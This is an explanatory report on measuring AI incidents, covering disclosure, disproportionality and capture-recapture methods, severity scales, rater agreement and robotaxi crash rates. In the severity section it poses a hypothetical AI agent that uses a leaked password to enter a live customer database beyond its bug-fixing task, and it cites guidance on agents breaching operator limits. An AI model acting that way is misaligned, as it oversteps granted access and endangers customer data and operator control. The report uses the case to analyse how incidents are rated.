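The share of undisclosed incidents fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but companies don't seem to have been learning from their own failures. Companies disclosed a type of risk for the first time on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of the company's own incident of that type. Most followed the release of ChatGPT, when many companies began to add warnings about AI at about the same time.

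### Who responds afterwards

Richards and colleagues used AIID to study what happens after an incident. Since 2023 its editors have tagged reports that contain a response, which they define as an official public statement by an organisation allegedly responsible for the incident. Only 163 of the reports the researchers analysed, on 48 of the 962 incidents, had this tag. The researchers found that 97% of these did not meet the definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims, parents or legislators, and others quoted a company's reply to a journalist. Five were official responses that a company had volunteered, including a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages. None of the five explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

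Tagged responses were more common for incidents with no known developer or operator than for those in which the same organisation had built and operated the system, even though responsibility is clearer in the latter. Incidents involving a single organisation made up 45% of the database and 33% of the incidents with tagged responses. Those with no known developer or operator, mostly deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with tagged responses. In one of these, fake nude images of students circulated at a New Jersey high school, and parents, the school, the police and legislators all reacted.

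With only 48 incidents, a few cases could change these percentages. The sample is useful for tracing how such a controversy unfolds and for comparing similar cases, but it cannot show how often companies respond to failures. A company's response enters AIID only if someone submits a report of it, so a missing tag does not mean the company did not respond.

### Disproportionality analysis

Drug regulators also lack denominators. They receive reports of suspected side effects, but *Detecting adverse high-order drug combinations from individual case safety reports* (2025) explains that they don't know how many people took each drug, so they cannot calculate how often a side effect occurs. Instead they use disproportionality analysis, which tests whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports on one product.

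The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, which *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026) credits to Evans and colleagues. Suppose an agency collects complaints about chatbots, and some of them mention self-harm:

| | Mention self-harm | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot A** | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| **All other chatbots** | 50 | 1,950 | 2,000 |

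The ratio is (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (50 ÷ 2,000), or 10% ÷ 2.5% = 4. With numbers this small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.4 to 6.6. *Investigating the Detection of Adverse Drug Events in a UK General Practice* (2013) uses a common rule, under which a ratio is a signal if the whole interval lies above 1, as chatbot A's does. *Drug-Associated Rhabdomyolysis in the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS)* (2025), which uses a closely related ratio to study the rapid breakdown of muscle tissue as a side effect, also requires more than 100 reports of the harm for a drug. Chatbot A would not meet that stricter rule. Strict rules help because an agency that checks thousands of combinations of product and harm will find some high ratios by chance.

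A signal justifies an investigation, but a ratio of 4 does not mean that chatbot A is four times as dangerous. The method works without exposure figures because the number of users cancels out. If chatbot A had ten times as many users and they behaved the same way, the agency would expect 200 self-harm complaints out of 2,000, which is still 10%. But the ratio also depends on a product's other complaints. If the company fixed its billing system and other complaints fell from 180 to 80, self-harm would make up 20 of 100 complaints and the ratio would double to 8, even though no more users had come to harm.

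Publicity can also create a signal. Suppose that five of the 185 complaints about chatbot A concern self-harm, giving a ratio of about 1.1. A newspaper then reports on a death linked to the chatbot, and 15 more people recognise their own earlier experience and complain. The agency now has 20 self-harm complaints out of 200 and a ratio of 4, although the chatbot's behaviour has not changed. Drug safety researchers call this notoriety bias. It arises because news stories tend to be about one harm. Publicity that increased every kind of complaint about chatbot A in the same proportion would not change the ratio. An analyst can partly check for the bias by calculating the ratio from complaints that arrived before the story.

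No published study appears to have applied the proportional reporting ratio to AI incidents. The closest work, *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), compares groups of people affected by one system. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the applicants to an automated lender but submits 35% of the complaints, which is 1.75 times its share. If its complaints per actual harm are at most 1.25 times the average, its risk of harm must be at least 1.75 ÷ 1.25 = 1.4 times the average. In tests on mortgage decisions and vaccine side effects, the method identified groups already known to suffer more harm, using a fraction of the data behind the original findings.

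This method requires knowing the make-up of the affected population, though not its size, and making an assumption about how readily different groups complain. It also requires individual complaints about a specific system, so Dai and colleagues explicitly exclude catalogues of accidents like AIID. The ordinary ratio would also be hard to use with AIID, because an entry can cover one victim or thousands, and for many entries nobody knows which product was involved.

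### Capture-recapture

Another statistical method uses the overlap between two databases to estimate how many events both missed. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and see how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

Suppose one database has 300 incidents, another has 400, and 60 appear in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 300 incidents, or 20%. If it finds 20% of all incidents, its 400 entries imply a total of 2,000:

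total = 300 × 400 ÷ 60 = 2,000

Together the databases contain 640 distinct incidents, so about 1,360 would be missing from both. The Chapman formula, a standard correction for small samples described in *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), gives a total of about 1,980 incidents, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,570 to 2,380.

That interval covers only chance variation. The estimate assumes that both databases cover the same period and kinds of event, that the analyst can reliably match their entries, and that being in one does not make an incident more likely to be in the other. Missed matches inflate the estimate. If the analyst recognised only 40 of the 60 shared incidents, it would rise to 3,000.

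The assumption of independence causes the most trouble for AI. Suppose 10,000 harms occur, newspapers report 2,000 of them, and two databases contain random samples of 300 and 400 of the reported harms. On average the databases will share 60 incidents, and the formula will give 2,000. That matches the number of harms reported but misses the other 8,000, which could not have entered either database. If the editors of both databases also favor the same sensational stories, the databases might share 120 incidents, and the estimate would fall to 1,000.

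The AIID and AIAAIC databases are connected. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, found that AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the 657 incidents in AIID in May 2024. AIID's largest sources were The Guardian, The Verge and The New York Times, which are also available to AIAAIC's contributors.

Nobody seems to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. Kumar and colleagues had the kind of data it would need: they gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 duplicates. But they point out that their sources overlap and were not a random sample, so the duplicates cannot show how many events nobody disclosed or found.

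Researchers have made similar estimates in other fields where deaths go unrecorded. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates how many fatal incidents went unreported by comparing which of several reporting systems recorded each known incident. For AI, a useful estimate would need at least one list that does not depend on the press, such as insurance claims or complaints to a regulator. Without one, an estimate from the existing databases would at best give another minimum for the number of incidents.

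## Measuring how severe an incident is

Each entry in an incident database adds one to the total, whether it describes a broken bus shelter or the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. Severity ratings could correct for this, but "severity" can mean the harm that occurred, the harm that could credibly have followed, or the seriousness of the failure, and existing scales differ in which of these they measure.

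### Harm, potential harm and failure

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to fix a bug in a test copy of its software. The agent finds a password that an engineer left in a file and uses it to log in to the live customer database. It looks around without changing or copying anything, then goes back to fix the bug. Someone notices the login the next morning.

No harm occurred, but the password also allowed the agent to delete customers' records, so harm could credibly have followed. How much would have depended on the company's backups. The failure itself was serious because the agent went beyond its task, the access controls did not stop it, and nobody noticed for hours. It would have been just as serious if the database had held only trivial data.

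*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits, whether or not they affect anyone outside. The login therefore counts as a control incident. The guidance defines a near miss as an event that could easily have become a control incident, so a near miss need not have come close to causing harm.

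The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from harm instead. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. The same failure can be classified in three ways. If the car injures a pedestrian, it is a harm event. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, it is a near miss, because only luck or an unusual intervention prevented the harm. If the crossing is empty, it is an "issue". The agent's login most resembles the empty crossing, since nothing harmful was about to happen.

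The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents, which involve actual harm, from hazards, which involve potential harm, and grades both by severity. More severe incidents are classed as serious incidents or disasters, and more severe hazards as serious hazards. Separating actual from potential harm at least keeps readers from mistaking a near miss for an injury.

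### Scales that rate harm

CSET's first severity scale, from 2021, allowed that mistake. In the definitions on the AI Incident Database's website, "moderate" harm covers both injuries and near-injuries, and "severe" harm means that a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". A fatal crash and a narrow escape could receive the same rating, and nobody could tell them apart afterwards without rereading the reports. The annotators marked severity as unclear or unknown for 16 of the about 100 incidents they had classified.

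The 2023 framework records whether harm occurred but leaves its severity and the number of people affected to future work. It separates tangible harm, such as injuries and financial losses, from intangible harm, such as discrimination or the loss of privacy. CSET's annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one case, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call that an inconvenience, while others would say that the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

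The MIT AI Risk Initiative's tracker uses a language model to rate the severity of each AIID entry in 13 categories of harm, each on a five-level scale from Negligible to Catastrophic. Ten of the categories derive from CSET's work. Five of these cover tangible harm: injury or death, financial loss, and damage to infrastructure, other property or the environment. The other five cover intangible harm: toxic or malicious content, discrimination, and violations of privacy, human or civil rights, and democratic norms. The team later added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

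*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original version, in which the model first summarised the reports and listed the harms they described. It then rated the severity of those harms from the structured list alone, because the commentary in news articles had contributed to wrong ratings.

The tracker rates the harm from individual incidents, so the agent's login would presumably be rated Negligible in all 13 categories. An incident with no reported harm of a given type would also be rated Negligible for that type, so a chart of Negligible ratings combines trivial harm with no harm. The scale also leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

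### Scales that rate what could have happened

Accidents at nuclear plants attracted international press attention in the 1980s, and governments had no common way to explain how serious an event was. In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design a scale comparable to those for earthquakes. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) sets out seven levels, with a level 0 for events that have no safety significance:

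| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Major accident | Chernobyl, 1986 |
| 6 | Serious accident | |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Three Mile Island, 1979 |
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | One death from radiation |
| 3 | Serious incident | |
| 2 | Incident | |
| 1 | Anomaly | |

The designers aimed to make each level about ten times as severe as the one below. Raters separately assess the effects on people and the environment, the damage to the barriers that contain radioactive material, and the state of "defence in depth", the layers of safeguards meant to stop a fault from becoming an accident. The highest of the three results becomes the rating.

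Defence in depth is on the list because most nuclear events harm nobody. If raters looked only at consequences, they would put all these events at level 0, from a trivial fault to the loss of nearly every safeguard. Raters can add a level for aggravating factors such as a poor safety culture or a single cause that disabled several safeguards. But an event without actual consequences cannot go above level 3, and the limit is lower where even a complete failure of the safeguards could not cause a major accident. Under these rules, the agent's login would always rate below an event that killed one person.

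Harm can also be a poor measure of severity when an emergency response succeeds. A prompt evacuation may keep radiation doses low after a very large release, so the IAEA bases its accident-level ratings on the quantity of radioactive material released.

INES would need major changes before anyone could use it for AI. It excludes malicious acts, whereas about half of the reported AI incidents in MIT's charts of the tracker data are classified as intentional. The IAEA also warns against using the ratings to compare the safety of countries or companies, because they report minor events differently and serious events are too rare for meaningful statistics. INES helps the public understand a single event, and the IAEA did not intend it to measure performance.

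Airlines have a method built for sorting and adding up events. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from a panel of the UN's aviation agency, describes the event risk classification, in which a safety specialist answers two questions about something that has already happened:

1. If the event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been?
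2. How effective were the barriers that still stood between the event and that accident?

The answers lead to a box in a grid with four rows and four columns. The four boxes in the bottom row share one score, which leaves 13 scores, rising exponentially from 1 for a benign event to 2,500. Unlike INES, the method does not cap the score for events that harm nobody, so an event in which an aircraft avoids a catastrophic collision only by luck can score 2,500.

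The first question is about the most credible outcome, which may differ from the worst one. This difference would matter even more for AI than for aircraft, because someone with enough imagination can connect almost any misbehaviour by a capable agent to a disaster. A scale based on the worst case would put nearly every incident at the top.

The score for the agent's login on the second question would depend heavily on facts that no news story is likely to contain. It would be low if deletions required a second person's approval and the company had tested its backups, but high if the agent's own restraint was all that protected the only copy of the data. The people who run an outside database could therefore rarely apply the method, although the company itself could.

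EU rules prescribe a related scheme for aviation. According to EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, raters identify the type of accident that an event would most likely have become, then estimate the potential loss of life from the size of the aircraft and how close it was to populated areas. A near collision involving a full airliner thus scores higher than one involving a two-seater, even if the pilots made the same mistake. This is appropriate for measuring potential harm, but the score doesn't measure how badly the pilots or their procedures failed.

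ICAO's panel notes that the airline method was not designed for other industries, that nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and that the working group behind it no longer meets. The method also assumes that accidents develop in sequence, as one barrier after another fails, which is doubtful for AI agents. NIST, NSA and CISA tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often. An agent that gets around one barrier may be able to get around the next in the same way, so barriers that look independent should count for less.

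The US agencies advise companies to establish severity scoring for control incidents and near misses, but have not supplied a scale of their own. They suggest considering what the agent did and how much it affected internal or external systems, and they list "Incident Severity Scores" under areas for future work. For now, two companies may give the same incident different scores.

### How far raters agree

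A severity scale is useful only if different people give the same event similar ratings. In a pilot published in June 2026, the MIT AI Risk Initiative asked two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research to read the raw reports on ten incidents. The sample had one incident from each of seven domains of risk, plus a second from each of the three most common. The reviewers independently rated every incident in the ten original categories of harm, which gave 100 pairs of severity ratings. They then discussed their disagreements and reached a consensus.

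Before that discussion, their agreement on severity was 0.31 on a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The calculation squares the gap between each pair of ratings, so that a 1 against a 2 counts as 1, while a 1 against a 4 counts as 9. It then compares the sum of these squares with the sum to expect if the reviewers had used each level just as often but distributed their ratings at random:

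kappa = 1 − (observed sum ÷ sum expected by chance)

In an invented example, two reviewers each rate 90 items at level 1 and 10 at level 3, but only four items get level 3 from both. The reviewers disagree on 12 items, by two levels each time, so the observed sum of squared differences is 12 × 4 = 48. By chance they would disagree on 18 items, for a sum of 72. Kappa is 1 − 48 ÷ 72 = 0.33, even though the reviewers agree on 88 of the 100 items.

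By a common convention, the MIT reviewers' kappa of 0.31 is "fair" agreement, two steps below "substantial". It is not the percentage of ratings on which they agreed. Most incidents cause only a few of the ten kinds of harm, so both reviewers probably saw no harm in many of the 100 ratings, and agreement on those raises kappa very little. The low value suggests that the reviewers often disagreed about the harder cases, where there was some harm and they had to decide how bad it was.

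The team also ran eight language models on the same incidents and compared their ratings with the consensus. On severity, several models met or exceeded the 0.31 baseline with the original instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 exceeded it by the widest margins, and Claude Opus 4.6 also reached it. But Haiku was the least consistent of the eight. Over three runs on the same incidents, its consistency averaged 69% across all five classification tasks, compared with 94% for Opus.

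The team concludes that models can approach the reliability of expert reviewers. But the comparison favors the models, because it measures the reviewers against each other and the models against the reviewers' consensus, which should contain fewer individual errors. If kappa behaves roughly like a correlation and errors are independent, a third reviewer as good as the first two would score about 0.38 against the average of their ratings. If their discussion had always produced the right answer, the third reviewer would score about 0.56 against the consensus. A model could therefore score above the reviewers' 0.31 and still be worse than either of them.

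The sample is also very small. The 100 severity ratings come from only ten incidents, so one confusing news report can affect several ratings at once. In the invented example, agreement on two more of the level-3 items would raise kappa from 0.33 to 0.56. The team chose the incidents by domain, not severity, so the sample may include few of the grave cases in which a wrong rating matters most. It is enough to show that experts disagree considerably and that models are worth testing further, but not to establish which model rates severity best.

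Performance on another of the five tasks, assigning incidents to the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, depended heavily on the instructions. Four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the team clarified the prompt, Opus matched the human baseline, but the team tested it on the same ten incidents that had guided the changes. The team plans a larger study with some incidents held back for testing.

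From earlier spot checks, Mylius estimated that around 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with more errors in categories that depend on interpretation than in those with numbers to check. Errors of this size may be tolerable for someone searching the database for serious cases, but they are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to add up the ratings.

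### Adding ratings together

Severity levels rank events but do not by themselves show how much worse one level is than another, so anyone who wants a total has to decide how much weight to give each level. That decision can reverse a comparison between 100 events at level 1 and a single event at level 4. If an analyst simply adds the levels, the level-1 events total 100 and the level-4 event counts as 4. If each level means ten times as much harm as the one below, the level-4 event counts as 1,000, while the level-1 events still total 100. The totals are equal when each level is about 4.6 times as bad as the one below, because 4.6 × 4.6 × 4.6 is roughly 100.

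The same choice can reverse a trend. Here are two invented years:

| | Year A | Year B |
|---|---|---|
| Level-1 events | 300 | 200 |
| Level-2 events | 40 | 20 |
| Level-4 events | 2 | 5 |
| Number of events | 342 | 225 |
| Sum of levels | 388 | 260 |
| Sum with tenfold steps | 2,700 | 5,400 |

Things improved by about a third according to the first two totals, but harm doubled according to the last. Tenfold steps between levels also magnify rating mistakes. If a rater moves one of year B's level-4 events up to level 5, the total rises from 5,400 to 14,400. Mylius considers errors of one level fairly common, and a single one can change the total by more than all the year's other events combined.

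The airline method can add scores because its designers built weights into them. ICAO's panel recommends using the sum to monitor whether an operation's risk is rising or falling. But the weights reflect a judgement about how much small events should matter, and users may change them. Nobody has set weights for AI incidents that others have adopted.

Some researchers use only the order of the severity ratings, which lets them compare patterns of harm without assuming that level 4 is twice, or a thousand times, as bad as level 2. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) applies such methods to 1,498 incidents from the MIT tracker. Each incident has 30 ratings, because each of ten kinds of harm is rated separately for direct harm, secondary harm and harm inferred from the incident information. *AI Harmonics* (2025) ranks the affected groups by how severe the harm to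 them is and measures how concentrated each category of harm is across that ranking. These methods cannot produce a total amount of harm. For most readers, a simpler solution is to publish the number of incidents at each level and let people apply their own weights.

Even that works only within one kind of harm. Mylius explicitly does not claim that the same level is equivalent across categories. Yet MIT's charts let users sort incidents by their highest rating in any category, which treats a level-4 privacy violation as equal to a level-4 physical injury. The highest rating also ignores how many kinds of harm an incident caused. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, families fell into debt and the system disproportionately accused immigrants, but an incident with only one of these harms could get the same overall rating.

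Different kinds of harm are hard to place on one severity scale. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses five levels adapted from CSET's and Mylius's work. The top level includes more than a million deaths, property damage of $100 billion to over $10 trillion, and a total surveillance state. Treating a million deaths as equivalent to the lower financial figure would value each life at $100,000, while using the higher figure would value it at $10 million. No comparable calculation exists for the surveillance state. People can reasonably disagree about such trade-offs, so a single index of AI harm would include a moral judgment that most of its readers would not see.

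### When one event outweighs a decade

In some fields, a few extreme events cause most of the harm. Statisticians call such losses heavy-tailed. Whether a field is like this depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become worse. Suppose each level is ten times as harmful as the one below but only five times as rare:

| Level | Expected events per decade | Harm per event | Expected harm |
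|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 200 | 10 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 100 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 10,000 | 16,000 |

Level 5 accounts for fewer than two of about 1,250 events but more than half of the expected harm. If such events occur independently, about one decade in five will have none. Total harm would be around 15,000 units in that decade and about 45,000 in a decade with three, even though the underlying danger is the same. Someone who saw only the quiet decade would underestimate the long-run average harm by half, even if they counted the small events carefully.

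If each level were instead 20 times as rare as the one below, small events would cause most of the harm, and the record of an ordinary year would be a fairly good guide. Nobody can yet tell which description fits AI as a whole, because the databases cover a short period and a rating scale puts everything above its highest threshold in one level. For example, the experts' scale rates both a million deaths and the end of humanity as Catastrophic.

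The answer probably differs between types of system. The IAEA points out that an accident with a radiation source for industrial imaging could never exceed level 4, however badly people handled it, because the source is too small. Delivery robots have a similar limit, since one robot can hurt only the people near it. An agent with access to many companies' systems, or a model that millions of people consult, has no obvious limit. A few years of records may show most of what can go wrong with delivery robots, but even a long record without serious harm would be weak evidence that the agent is safe. Ratings of potential harm and of the failures themselves are therefore more important for the agent, provided that small events are informative about large ones.

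## Turning counts into rates

To turn a count of harms into a rate, analysts divide it by exposure, the number of opportunities for harm. Airlines can track accidents per million flights, but for most uses of AI nobody publishes the exposure. Analysts also have to decide what counts as an opportunity, and that decision can change the rate.

### The choice of denominator

Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, describes three possible denominators for AI incident rates in medicine. The smallest unit is the model output, which includes every prediction, risk score or alert, whether or not a clinician sees it. A larger unit is the AI-assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The largest is the patient encounter in which any AI system was active.

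Suppose a hospital links 30 cases of harm to AI in one year and 36 in the next. In between, it installs monitoring software that doubles the number of model outputs:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 3 million | 6 million | From 10 to 6 per million |
| AI-assisted decisions | 60,000 | 60,000 | From 5 to 6 per 10,000 |
| Encounters involving AI | 15,000 | 18,000 | 2 per 1,000 in both years |

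In this invented case, harm fell by 40% per output, rose by 20% per decision and stayed level per encounter. A company could lower its rate per output without reducing harm by having its software produce more alerts that nobody reads.

The output is also the hardest unit to use, because one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs and current health records cannot show which of them contributed to an injury. Encounters are the easiest to estimate, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment. Decisions come closest to the moment when AI affects care, and hospitals could count them if their electronic records flagged AI advice, which most don't. Santoro also wants rates broken down by race, gender, insurance status and type of care, since an average for the whole hospital can hide a group of patients that fares much worse.

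An incident rate needs a count of uses as its denominator, and adoption figures don't provide one. Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but no regulator knows how many hiring decisions AI influences.

### What the US crash order collects

Santoro regards automated vehicles as the one area of AI that largely avoids this problem, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven. In the US, though, companies must report crashes but not miles driven.

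Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required named manufacturers and operators to report crashes. Its order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. Companies must report a crash only if the system was engaged during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

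NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets the current crash-reporting rules. They took effect on 16 June 2025 and run for three years from April 2025, when the order was issued. A company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if anyone died or went to hospital, if a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or if an airbag deployed. For automated driving systems, companies must also report a crash within five days if any vehicle needed towing.

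Companies must include less serious crashes involving automated driving systems in a monthly report if the damage probably exceeds $1,000. Below that threshold, a company must still report a crash if its vehicle was the only one involved or struck something, but usually not if another car hit it. Companies that fail to report fully and on time face fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation.

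The earlier rules covered every crash involving an automated driving system, however minor the damage, and often required several companies to report the same crash. According to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*, duplicate reports had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. The agency also replaced a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes with the five-day one, partly because its own follow-up often took several days to begin. These changes are reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but they make trends harder to interpret, because the number of reports could fall in mid-2025 even if the cars drove the same way as before.

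Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they operate or how far those vehicles travel. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* page therefore warns that a company may have more crashes simply because its vehicles drove many more miles. Counts for Level 2 systems also depend on how carmakers learn of crashes. A carmaker whose cars transmit data after a crash learns of more crashes than one that has to wait for owners to complain, so better monitoring can make its cars look worse.

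### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Most of what we know about robotaxi crash rates concerns Waymo, which voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. The latest independent comparison, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund.

The IIHS researchers started from the crash reports that companies had sent to NHTSA for 2021 to 2024. They removed hundreds of duplicates, as well as incidents in which the automation was off, the vehicle was not on a public road or no real crash took place. For each of the remaining 736 crashes, they judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted a crash in which an airbag deployed, but not one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22% of the crashes met this standard. Of these, 64 involved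 Waymo vehicles with no human driver, over about 50 million miles. Human drivers in the same places would have had about 200 such crashes over that distance, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower.

The company's own analysis, Waymo's *Safety Impact*, covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and concentrates on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments. It uses the methods of a series of peer-reviewed papers, the latest of which, by Kusano and colleagues in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles. In this table the first row comes from the IIHS study and the others from Waymo's data:

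| Type of crash | Miles | Waymo crashes | Expected at human rate | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable | 50 million | 64 | 200 | −68% (−75% to −59%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 271 million | 80 | 437 | −82% (−85% to −77%) |
| Any injury | 271 million | 183 | 1,023 | −82% (−85% to −79%) |
| Serious injury or death | 271 million | 3 | 58 | −95% (−99% to −85%) |

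The expected numbers, and Waymo's crash counts in the lower three rows, are calculated from the published rates and differences. The intervals are based on the Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exactly known. They are narrow enough to rule out chance as the explanation for Waymo's lower rates, but the human benchmark is a larger source of uncertainty than chance.

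Human drivers do not report every crash to the police, whereas robotaxi companies report almost all of theirs, so an uncorrected comparison makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo corrects the human rate for injury crashes using an estimate that 32% of them are never reported to the police. Dividing the police-reported rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Waymo's injury crash rate is 82% lower than the human rate with this correction and would still be about 74% lower without it. Waymo does not correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which if anything makes its advantage there look smaller than it is.

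The IIHS researchers instead addressed the mismatch by discarding robotaxi crashes that a person would not have reported. They found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. That agreement is reassuring, although both analyses rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage.

The results for single cities are less consistent. In San Francisco, IIHS found that Waymo had 35% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different kinds of crash and different years. Waymo also adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its cars drive most. This gives a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. In Austin, IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate, based on very few crashes.

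Waymo's advantage also varies by type of crash. Up to June 2026, its cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and in 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. The advantage was smallest for front-to-rear collisions, which made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Its cars had 88 of these, compared with 169 for human drivers. The figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

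Insurance claims provide a check that does not depend on police records. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. Robotaxis are newer than the average car, which might explain some of the difference, but the reductions were still 86% and 90% compared with the latest generation of human-driven cars.

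Researchers cannot calculate these rates for Waymo's competitors. The IIHS researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox, but without mileage they could not tell whether those numbers were high or low. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types among automated and human-driven vehicles, much as drug regulators compare the mix of complaints about a product. This method covers every company that reports crashes, but it cannot show how often any company's vehicles crash.

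Even with good data, people can easily compare the wrong units. According to Waymo's page, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A robotaxi company counts its own vehicles in crashes, so its rate should be compared with a per-vehicle figure such as 3.3. Using 1.9 would make robotaxis look nearly twice as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

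### When nothing has gone wrong yet

Waymo has had no serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so it reports 100% fewer there than human drivers. A record of zero is stronger evidence of safety when there were more chances for something to go wrong.

If each trial has a probability p of causing harm, the probability of no harm in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the highest value still reasonably compatible with a record of no harm, meaning the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, which statisticians call the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 100 trials without harm, for example, the upper limit is about 3%.

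Waymo had driven 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles, so the upper limit on its rate of serious-injury crashes there is 3 ÷ 67.1 = 0.045 per million miles, well below the human benchmark of 0.15. It had driven only 8.6 million miles in the Atlanta area, which gives an upper limit of 0.35, above the human benchmark of 0.22. Average human drivers would have had about a 15% chance of covering the same distance there without a serious-injury crash. The "100%" reduction is therefore strong evidence in Los Angeles but weak evidence in Atlanta.

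Deaths are rarer, so measuring their rate takes much more driving. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate for human drivers at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show with 95% confidence that its robotaxis' rate is no higher than 1.1, a company would need about 273 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.1 × 100 million). The more commonly quoted figure of 275 million assumes a human rate of 1.09. A single death would raise the requirement to around 430 million miles.

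Waymo's driverless cars have only just reached that scale, with 271.3 million miles in total. The calculation also assumes that every mile tests the same system on comparable roads. Waymo keeps releasing new software, so its early miles partly reflect versions no longer in use. The national death rate also includes freeways and country roads, while Waymo's cars have mostly driven on city streets.

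The same rule applies to other AI systems if someone counts the trials. Suppose an AI agent has completed 10,000 tasks without deleting anything it should have kept. The true rate could still be 3 in 10,000, so a company that ran a million such tasks a day could expect up to 300 wrongful deletions daily. This assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, which is less likely to be true of a general-purpose agent than of a car that stays in one city.

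### Estimating a trend from poor data

Most AI harms have no measure of exposure equivalent to mileage. For these cases, Mengesha and colleagues propose judging only whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling between two periods, without measuring the exact rate.

The analyst begins with a precise question in four parts, which the researchers abbreviate as SORT: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count and the timeframe. Their main example is about conversations between US users and chatbots (the subject) in which the user seeks support for suicidal thoughts or self-harm (the opportunity). The risk event is that the chatbot encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it, and the timeframe is a calendar year. Another analyst might count people instead of conversations, or only teenagers, and get a different answer, but the format makes these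 choices visible.

Next, the analyst estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available:

| Tier | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports |
| 2 | An estimate assembled from several partial sources |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains |

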